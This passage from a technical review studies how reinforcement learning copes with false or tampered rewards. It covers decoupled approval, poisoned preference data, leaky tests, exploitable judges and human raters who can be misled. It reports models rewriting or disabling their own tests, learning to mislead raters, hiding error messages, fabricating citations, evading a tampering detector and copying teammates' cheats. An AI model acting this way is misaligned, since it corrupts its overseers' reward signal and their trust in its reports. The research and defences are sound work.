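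False records can also mix with the honest ones, but then they can't do much harm. Records that closely resemble the honest data shift the estimate only slightly. Those that try to shift it a long way look different, and the algorithm can separate them out. For the mean of data whose variance is at most σ² in every direction, Charikar and colleagues gave an efficient algorithm that returns on the order of 1/α candidates, the best of which has an error of order

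$$\sigma\,\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\alpha)}{\alpha}}$$

The error does not grow with the number of dimensions, although the algorithm needs more records when there are more dimensions.

Semi-verified learning adds a small set of trusted records, which the learner uses to choose from the list of candidates. In the example, if honest ratings rarely fall more than 10 points from their average, a single trusted rating of 53 is enough to identify the middle cluster. Choosing among m candidates takes on the order of log m trusted records. Because the untrusted data has already reduced the possibilities to a few, this can succeed even with far fewer trusted records than dimensions.

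The guarantees are stronger for some problems than for others. Charikar and colleagues say that their general bound is essentially vacuous for one example of linear classification, a problem closer than mean estimation to learning pass-or-fail rewards. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) says that earlier algorithms produced only low-accuracy lists, so learners that chose from those lists also had large errors. It cites the best possible rates for semi-verified learning as an open question.

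Tampering can violate the central assumption that a real share of the data is honest. The coding agent's verifier passes every edit, so none of the records of edits are honest (α is zero), and the candidates drawn from those records need not include the truth. The learner can then find out that editing is bad only from the trusted records, and if those are a random sample, they may not include any edits. When edits make up 1% of attempts, a random sample of 100 attempts includes no edits 37% of the time. An inspector would have to check 299 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

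### A correct verifier every few steps

During training, a designer could also use the checking budget for occasional steps with correct rewards. Egashira and colleagues tested this in their arithmetic experiments by alternating between a flawed verifier and a correct one. When training with the flawed verifier alone led to a plateau, using the correct verifier once every 10 steps was enough to reduce the effect to a delay. In a run of 500 steps with 256 responses each, that is about 12,800 correctly scored responses.

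Preventing a collapse took much more frequent use of the correct verifier. When the flawed verifier rewarded "python", sparse use only slowed the collapse slightly. Using the correct verifier every second step prevented the collapse, but that means scoring half of all responses correctly.

Even when training succeeded, the models in most cases kept the behaviour that the flawed verifier rewarded, and that verifier's false positive rate rose to 100%. The models learned to combine the trigger with correct reasoning. Once every response passed the flawed verifier, all further learning came from the steps that used the correct verifier.

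No theorem gives how often the verifier must be correct, and average rewards do not predict it. When the verifier is correct only every tenth step, a wrong answer containing "python" earns 0.9 on average and a correct answer earns 1. This satisfies the gap condition with ρ = 0.9, yet training collapsed. One likely reason is that, as with the unreliable triggers, the models could not produce correct answers at will. But this does not explain why a correct verifier every second step was enough, because a wrong answer with the trigger then still earns 0.5 on average, more than the roughly 0.2 that an ordinary attempt earned at the start.

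The method also assumes that the model can't tell which verifier will score it. If the coding agent could see from the arrangement of the files when protected tests would run, it could solve the task honestly in those steps and edit the tests in all the others. The correct rewards would then do nothing to discourage editing.

### Feedback about other states

A correct verifier is unnecessary if enough different sources can judge the same thing. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent gets evidence about a state's reward only by visiting that state. Everitt and colleagues define decoupled feedback, in which an agent in one state receives a report about the reward of another, randomly chosen state. The report is blank if the other state can't be judged from the agent's current one.

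One assumption is that false reports depend on where the agent is when it receives them. For example, a sensor that short-circuits in the shower may misreport every room while the robot is in the shower, but it works elsewhere. A second assumption is that at most q states cause false reports, and the designer may also know that certain states are safe.

The house robot with two rooms shows the difference. All rewards are 0 or 1, and the robot knows that at most one room causes false reports.

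| | Reports received in the kitchen | Reports received in the shower | Possible true rewards (kitchen, shower) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | Kitchen 0 | Shower 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| Decoupled feedback | Kitchen 0, shower 1 | Kitchen 0, shower 1 | (0, 1) |

With decoupled feedback, the robot receives the same pair of reports in both rooms. If the true rewards were anything other than 0 and 1, both rooms would cause false reports, which the assumption rules out. The robot can therefore conclude that the shower is better.

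The robot was lucky that the reports agreed. Had they differed, it would have known that one room was causing false reports, but not which one. Everitt and colleagues proved that a learner can always find the true reward of every state if it can judge each state from either

- at least one state that it knows to be safe, or
- more than 2q states.

At most q of the reports are false, so if more than 2q states provide reports, more than half of the reports are true. The true reports all agree, so a majority vote gives the right answer. With q = 1, the robot would need reports from three rooms.

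The learner also has to visit enough states to collect the reports. Everitt and colleagues show that the expected time is finite, but their bound is extremely loose, at nearly 10¹⁷ steps for a grid of 25 squares with five actions. Once the learner knows the true rewards, it can use a standard algorithm, and its average regret goes to zero. With these reports, average regret also goes to zero for the Bayesian agent that can lose almost everything when it has only ordinary rewards.

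Several existing methods provide some feedback of this kind. A person may evaluate situations while the agent is back in a laboratory where nothing can interfere with the evaluation. An agent might also learn what people value from stories, which can describe any state and which it can receive in many places. Watching a person act is less reliable, because the person's choices mainly give information about nearby states. If the agent misreads those choices in one state and has no evidence from other states about that state's value, it may wrongly conclude that the person wants to be there.

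For the coding agent, a separate machine with the original tests can serve as the safe state. The agent submits its program to that machine, so its edits to its own copy of the tests don't affect the verdict.

Decoupled feedback fails when the error depends on what is being judged. A rater who finds flattering answers convincing will overrate them wherever and whenever they are rated. All reports about such an answer are false in the same way, so a majority vote repeats the error. The limit q can also fail if the agent does something that falsifies reports in many states at once. Everitt and colleagues leave open what happens when the agent's actions can change the corruption function.

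### Rating an action other than the one taken

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) turned the idea into a training method that works with neural networks. The method uses approval, a supervisor's rating of how good an action is, including its long-term consequences. Because the rating already covers those consequences, the learner looks for the highest-rated action at each moment and does not plan ahead.

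Approval alone does not prevent tampering. If the supervisor's rating arrives after the action, an action that interferes with the rating also interferes with its own evaluation. Decoupled approval separates the two. At each step the method

1. draws an action from the current policy, and the agent carries it out;
2. draws a second action independently from the same policy, and asks the supervisor to rate that one;
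3. updates the policy using the rating of the second action only.

The agent can still corrupt ratings, but the corruption no longer favours the action that caused it. Suppose the supervisor gives solving the task a 1 and editing the tests a 0, and editing adds 10 to whatever rating arrives next. If the rating always concerned the action just taken, solving would earn 1 and editing would earn 10. Now suppose the action just taken and the action being rated are drawn independently, and the policy edits 1% of the time. Editing then adds 0.1 to the rating on average, whichever action is being rated. Solving earns 1.1 on average and editing earns 0.1, so the difference is still 1.

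The guarantee requires the corruption to add the same amount to every rating the agent might have asked for. If k is the rated action, d(k) its true rating and c the amount added, the expected policy gradient update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(d(k)+c)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[d(k)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k)\big]$$

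The last term splits into a product because c depends on the action taken, which is independent of k. The product's final factor is zero because the probabilities of all actions must always add up to 1. The expected update is therefore the same as it would be without corruption, however large c is and whether or not the supervisor recognises tampering.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in REALab, the simulated world where the distance between two blocks stores the agent's feedback. The agent had to collect apples, including a large one behind a locked door. The researchers counted an episode as involving tampering if the true and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10.

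| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on true rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

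The agent trained on true rewards gained nothing by tampering, so its 6% probably came from accidental collisions with the blocks. The policy gradient version of decoupled approval matched that figure. However, most of the improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning came from using approval, even without decoupling. Agents trained on approval without decoupling tampered when they happened to pass the blocks but didn't seek them out. Each method had only two training runs, and the approval ratings came from a network trained on true rewards, which is a better supervisor than most designers will have.

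The penalty for detected tampering failed, even though the detector caught every episode with tampering by an agent that had not trained against it. An agent that did train against it learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

The Q-learning version needs another correction, because the two draws are independent only for a given policy, and the policy changes during training. In periods when it favours tampering, the agent is more likely to tamper and the supervisor is more likely to be asked to rate tampering, so inflated ratings coincide with tampering. The correction makes smaller updates for actions that the agent often asks about. In a test with two actions, 98 of 100 runs with the correction favoured the right action at least 80% of the time, compared with 15 without the correction and none without decoupling.

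Other methods use parts of the same design. *MONA* (2025) combines optimising the immediate step with an overseer's approval of its future consequences. This removes the incentive for hacks that take several steps to set up, but not for single-step hacks, which the paper argues are easier to address. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) issues the reward when the agent selects an action, before it takes effect, so the action cannot interfere with its own reward.

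Decoupled approval is vulnerable to actions that raise their own ratings more than those of other actions. For instance, when the coding agent edits tests, it might also leave a note in the files telling reviewers that this is approved practice. Suppose the note adds 10 to the rating of edits and nothing to the rating of solutions. If the agent edits 1% of the time, reviewers asked about editing give it an average rating of 0.1, which is still below the rating of 1 for solving. Above 10%, editing gets the higher average rating, and each update makes it more common. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a guarantee could survive if such actions are rare enough at every step, but they did not prove one.

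The supervisor must also accurately rate actions that the agent may never carry out. That is harder than judging a result, because the supervisor has to predict what the action would lead to.

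## Which assumptions hold for which kinds of tampering

Decoupled approval works only if tampering adds the same amount to every rating, and each of the other guarantees also depends on some assumption about which rewards are false. Six assumptions matter most:

1. Errors are random once the true reward is known. The sign of J then determines the direction of learning.
2. The corruption rate stays fixed during training, as it does in all the standard models of corrupted samples.
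3. False records are a minority, both overall and among the records of each behaviour. Otherwise a learner may follow a false majority.
4. Total corruption has a limit that does not grow with the length of training. Regret bounds based on a corruption budget are useful only in this case.
5. The designer knows of some states or tasks where the rewards are accurate, and can use them to check the rest.
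6. Tampering raises the reward of a bad action by less than its gap, so the best action still looks best.

No guarantee needs all six. Which of them hold depends on where the false rewards come from.

### Outsiders who poison preference data

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the policy trains on the reward model's scores. An outsider who flips some of the recorded choices is the kind of adversary the classical models describe. The outsider's access to the data limits the number of flips, and the policy's behavior does not raise that limit.

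Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, published in September, prove a guarantee for this case. A learner acts for K episodes, and after each one a person compares the episode with a fixed reference. An adversary sees the answer and may flip it, at most C times in all. The aim is to do well in the worst episodes, so regret concerns the average reward over the worst share α of them. It is of order

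$$\frac{d}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{K}{\alpha}} + \frac{dC}{\kappa\,\alpha}$$

up to logarithmic factors and smaller terms. Here d is the number of features that determine the reward, and κ measures how strongly the comparisons respond to differences in reward. The harm is proportional to C, as in linear bandits, but the factor 1/α makes each flip up to five times as costly when α is 0.2.

The method limits the effect of each flip by giving less weight to unfamiliar episodes. Before it receives a comparison, it computes a score u, which is higher when the earlier data contain less information about episodes with those features. It then gives the comparison a weight of 1 or χ/u, whichever is smaller, where χ is a threshold fixed in advance. This weakens an adversary who concentrates false records on rare cases, as in Kearns and Li's construction.

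In a small simulation with 20 flips among 6,000 comparisons, the weighting roughly halved the final regret, from about 5,400 to about 2,650. But the learner needs a valid upper limit on C. A version that assumed no corruption sometimes had lower regret, but with 80 flips, or 1.3% of the comparisons, its confidence set missed the true reward in every trial. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) assumes that an attacker corrupts a fixed share ε of the stored data rather than a fixed number.

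A designer may find it hard to supply a valid limit. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose between two AI responses and explain their choices. In 200 trials, the explanation page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They failed to notice 91% of the time, so asking raters to confirm their choices is a poor test for poisoning. The usual check of a reward model's accuracy is not much better, since accuracy fell by only 0.9 points when Wu randomly flipped 10% of the labels in a preference data set.

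The same number of flips can also do different amounts of damage, depending on which pairs are flipped. Flipping 30% of the labels left the reward signal largely intact when Wu chose the pairs with the clearest difference in quality, but nearly destroyed it when Wu chose the pairs closest in quality.

Limiting the number of false labels does not limit the number of false rewards. A reward model that learns a mistake from a few hundred flipped labels can repeat it every time it scores a response, so a policy trained against that model may receive false rewards indefinitely.

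### Fixed flaws in tests

The flaws in a set of unit tests don't change during training, but the policy could learn to exploit them, which would increase the share of false rewards. The best evidence that this share can stay fixed is Zhang's preregistered experiment of July 2026, which found that leaky tests inflated the training reward but made almost no difference on new tasks. False positives made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a change small enough to be due to chance.

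Those figures come from a Qwen model and 400 training steps. To find out whether growth takes longer, Zhang trained two other small models, deepseek-coder-1.3b and Llama-3.2-1B, for 800 steps, with the criteria for growth fixed in advance. Neither model met any of them. The result for deepseek-coder is fairly strong, because the test could have detected a rise of 0.43 points per 100 steps. The Llama result is weaker, because the test had a roughly 63% chance of missing a rise of about four points over the whole run.

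The same wrong program passes the same weak tests every time, so these errors are not random once the true reward is known. They are a minority overall but can be a majority on particular tasks. On tasks where Zhang's check before training had found leaks, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks. In about 12% of the groups with at least one pass, every passing program was a false positive, so those groups reinforced only programs that the larger test set rejected.

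A local majority of false rewards may do some harm that doesn't show up in the average. On new tasks with leaky tests, the Qwen model trained on the leaky rewards did 1.6 points worse than its counterpart. But the deepseek-coder model trained on them did 1.4 points better than its counterpart, so neither figure is reliable.

The designer can also treat the tasks where the check found no leaks as an approximate clean region. Zhang calculates that repairing the tests for the worst 18 of the 250 tasks would remove about half of the false positives, though some of those come from faults in the larger test set.

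### Judge models that accept empty or formulaic answers

A fault in a judge model can affect every question at once. Gupta and Joshi report that in the experiment where 5 of 10 runs collapsed, the policy settled on empty responses within about 170 steps. Another judge in their survey wrongly rewarded stock opening phrases, and 94% of the policy's responses turned into one such phrase. False rewards may be a small minority when such a run starts, but they become common as training continues.

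All ten runs used the same judge, so no single corruption rate measured in advance could have fit both the runs that collapsed and the runs that didn't. The rate can also change during training without a collapse. When a weak judge scored medical answers against a list of criteria, the share of newly credited criteria that had been credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65% during training. A strong judge showed no such trend.

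Repairing the judge helps, but only against known faults. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a judge to reject the triggers they had discovered. Average false positives per run fell from 655 to 42, and none of the eight earlier collapses on two sets of problems recurred. A new search still found triggers that the repaired judges accepted between 9% and 31% of the time.

Adding more judges may not supply a clean majority, because their errors overlap. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading models together provided the equivalent of only about two independent votes, too few to outvote even one false report.

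### Graders the policy can overwrite

In Countdown-Code, the arithmetic puzzle from March 2026 in which a model can rewrite its own test, cheating always gets at least as much reward as a correct solution. Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models on the observed reward, and only two, both from the Qwen family, learned to cheat. The other six improved at the real task.

The researchers then took the models that had not cheated and fine-tuned them on o4-mini's worked solutions, of which 1.2%, fewer than 200, were cheats. The models still almost never cheated when reinforcement learning began. But Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B soon learned to, and by the final evaluation they were cheating on over 96% of problems. Llama-3.1-8B never learned to cheat, and Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%.

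A corruption rate of 1.2% is nearly harmless in a fixed sample, and it was nearly harmless right after fine-tuning. The damage came in the next stage, when the reward for cheating changed how often the models cheated. The examples also influenced how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always disabled the check, which is one of the ways o4-mini had cheated. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to cheat without examples, always changed the target number instead.

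The share of cheats seems to matter more than their number. In a smaller data set of 2,000 examples, 100 cheats were enough for Llama-3.2-3B to end up cheating about 80% of the time. The larger set had nearly twice as many cheats but also far more honest solutions.

A known clean region is the easiest of the six assumptions to satisfy here. A designer can compute the true reward exactly from a copy of the original problem stored where the model can't change it. The experiment used this copy only for measurement, but a designer could train on it.

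### Human raters whom the system can mislead

When the reward comes from human raters instead of test files, a policy can tamper with it by changing what the raters believe about its work. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this with two models of about 7 billion parameters, one that answered questions about long passages and one that wrote programs. Raters had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program. After RLHF, the raters' approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, although the output was hardly more often correct.

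On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the rate at which raters accepted its wrong answers rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one of the question-answering experiments, and by 18.3 points in programming. The rate would have stayed the same if the raters' errors had been random given the truth, but the models had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence and to write programs that were harder to read.

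The training reward came from reward models for the questions and from each task's two simplest tests for the programs, not from these raters. The trained models learned to satisfy those substitutes in ways that also misled people.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, developed a theory of raters who see only part of what happened. The rater forms a belief about the rest and rates the result accordingly. For a policy π, let J(π) be the average true reward (not Youden's index here) and J_obs(π) the average reward the rater believes it earned. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which the rater overestimates the reward, and E⁻ the average amount by which the rater underestimates it. Then

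$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = J(\pi) + E^{+}(\pi) - E^{-}(\pi)$$

RLHF looks for the policy with the highest J_obs. If that policy earns less true reward than the best policy, it must have a higher E⁺ or a lower E⁻ than the best policy, since its J_obs is at least as high. Lang and colleagues call the first case deceptive inflation, because the policy looks better than it is. The second is overjustification, where the policy gives up true reward to make a better impression, for instance by filling its logs with needless detail.

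The paper's main example is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. When an installation fails, reporting the error has a true reward of 0.3, because the user can then fix the problem, and hiding it has a true reward of 0. A user who sees no error thinks there is a 70% chance that the installation worked, and so gives a rating of 0.7. Hiding the error therefore inflates its reward by 0.7, more than twice the true gap of 0.3 between the two actions. The gap condition fails even though the user's belief might be reasonable for software in general.

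A perfectly rational rater who knew exactly how the policy behaves would make no such error on average, but Lang and colleagues consider that case unrealistic. A designer who knows how the rater forms beliefs can sometimes work out the true reward from the ratings. In other cases, very different reward functions fit the same feedback, and the designer cannot tell which is correct by collecting more ratings of the same kind.

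Raters may also share a preference unrelated to what they can see. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) identifies a form of rater bias that predicts when a reward model will favour agreement with the user over correctness. Hiring more raters removes such a bias only if their errors differ. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) warns that shared working conditions may bias raters in the same direction, and checking whether they agree would then miss the problem.

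More recent evidence about false signals of quality comes from fabricated citations, which look real to anyone who does not check them. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions to twelve versions of open models. The fabrication rate rose from 4.8% before post-training, the stage that includes fine-tuning and human feedback, to 56.7% after it. Asking for citations increased fabrication sharply in the post-trained models but not in the base models.

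A scoring model given only the surface features of citations rated the post-trained output higher 86% of the time, mainly because that output contained more citations. But Naboulsi had predicted that fabrication would increase most where it was most tempting, and it didn't. The models may also have been following the instruction to cite something. The study didn't vary the training reward, and Naboulsi's verdict is "possibly, but not proven".

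### Cheating that spreads between agents

Several standard models assume that whether an adversary can falsify one record is independent of whether it can falsify any other. That assumption fails if one agent's cheating makes another's more likely. Vaid gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that only a forbidden trick could pass. Of the agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated as well, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

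Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. The share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% within three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

This kind of dependence makes the number of false records much less predictable. With independent errors at a rate of 10%, the earlier sample of 1,000 episodes usually had 80 to 120 false labels. If the agents instead work in 50 teams of 20, and each team has a 10% chance that all its members cheat, the expected number is still 100, but the usual range is about 20 to 180. A guarantee that holds for any share of corruption up to a fixed limit would still apply, but the limit would have to be high enough to cover the bad cases.

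An accurate verifier doesn't necessarily stop cheating from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw these cheats in the team's record copied the behaviour. Warnings from honest agents worked better. In the networks, these warnings kept cheating at 12% instead of 30%.

The result varied greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted most of the first cheats. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem. The agents' weights were fixed, so the cheating spread through what they read, not through training. Cheating could enter training later if a developer fine-tuned a model on the team's accepted work, which is how cheats reached the models in Countdown-Code.

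### Reach, payoff and persistence

A false reward can take over training only if the policy produces the rewarded behaviour often enough for training to reinforce it. Some exploits are very easy to find. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, planted bugs in simple verifiers and searched a fixed pool of answer templates for wrong answers that passed. For mathematics, the search found one within two attempts in 94 of 100 trials, and within four attempts in every trial. But the pool contained many likely exploits, and a language model may never produce one that works. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with eight biases planted in judges. Policies exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, and never exploited the other two.

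The error must also earn more reward than the policy's own honest attempts, which may be much worse than a perfect solution. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) placed hidden solutions and exploitable bugs within reach of five released models as they played three puzzle games. For most models and games, cheating became more common as the puzzles got harder. Explicitly forbidding cheating reduced it but did not eliminate it. The models were not being trained, but the increase with difficulty matches the calculation for the coding agent, where edits spread faster when honest solutions often fail.

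Persistence means that the same behaviour keeps earning the false reward on new tasks. Most of the wrong programs that pass Zhang's leaky tests don't meet this condition, because each works on only one task. If the model submits such a program for all 250 tasks and it passes one, the average reward is 0.004, while an empty answer that a judge always accepts earns an average of 1.

A habit can also persist in an agent's memory. Roth and colleagues had three models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with the answer in a hidden file. The models often played several games before they first opened the file, but after that they almost always cheated again.

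The table shows whether each assumption holds. None of these sources produces errors that are random given the truth. The leaky tests still did little measurable harm, so losing a guarantee because an assumption fails does not mean damage is certain.

| Source of false rewards | Random given the truth | Fixed rate | Corrupted minority | Bounded total | Known clean region | Inflation below the gap |
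|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders who poison preference data | No | Yes | Usually, overall | Yes, for labels | Only if some data was out of reach | No |
| Fixed flaws in tests | No | Yes, in small models so far | Overall, but not on leaky tasks | No | Roughly, from a check before training | No, a wrong program can earn as much as a correct one |
| Judges that accept empty or formulaic answers | No | No | Only at first | No | Only with a different kind of check | No |
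| Graders the policy can overwrite | No | No | Only at first | Only once someone blocks access | Yes, with a protected copy | No |
| Human raters who can be misled | No | No | Not reliably | No | Where raters can check everything | Sometimes, for mild flattery |
| Cheating that spreads between agents | No | No | Not once agents see an accepted cheat | No | If an agent reports the faulty test | No |
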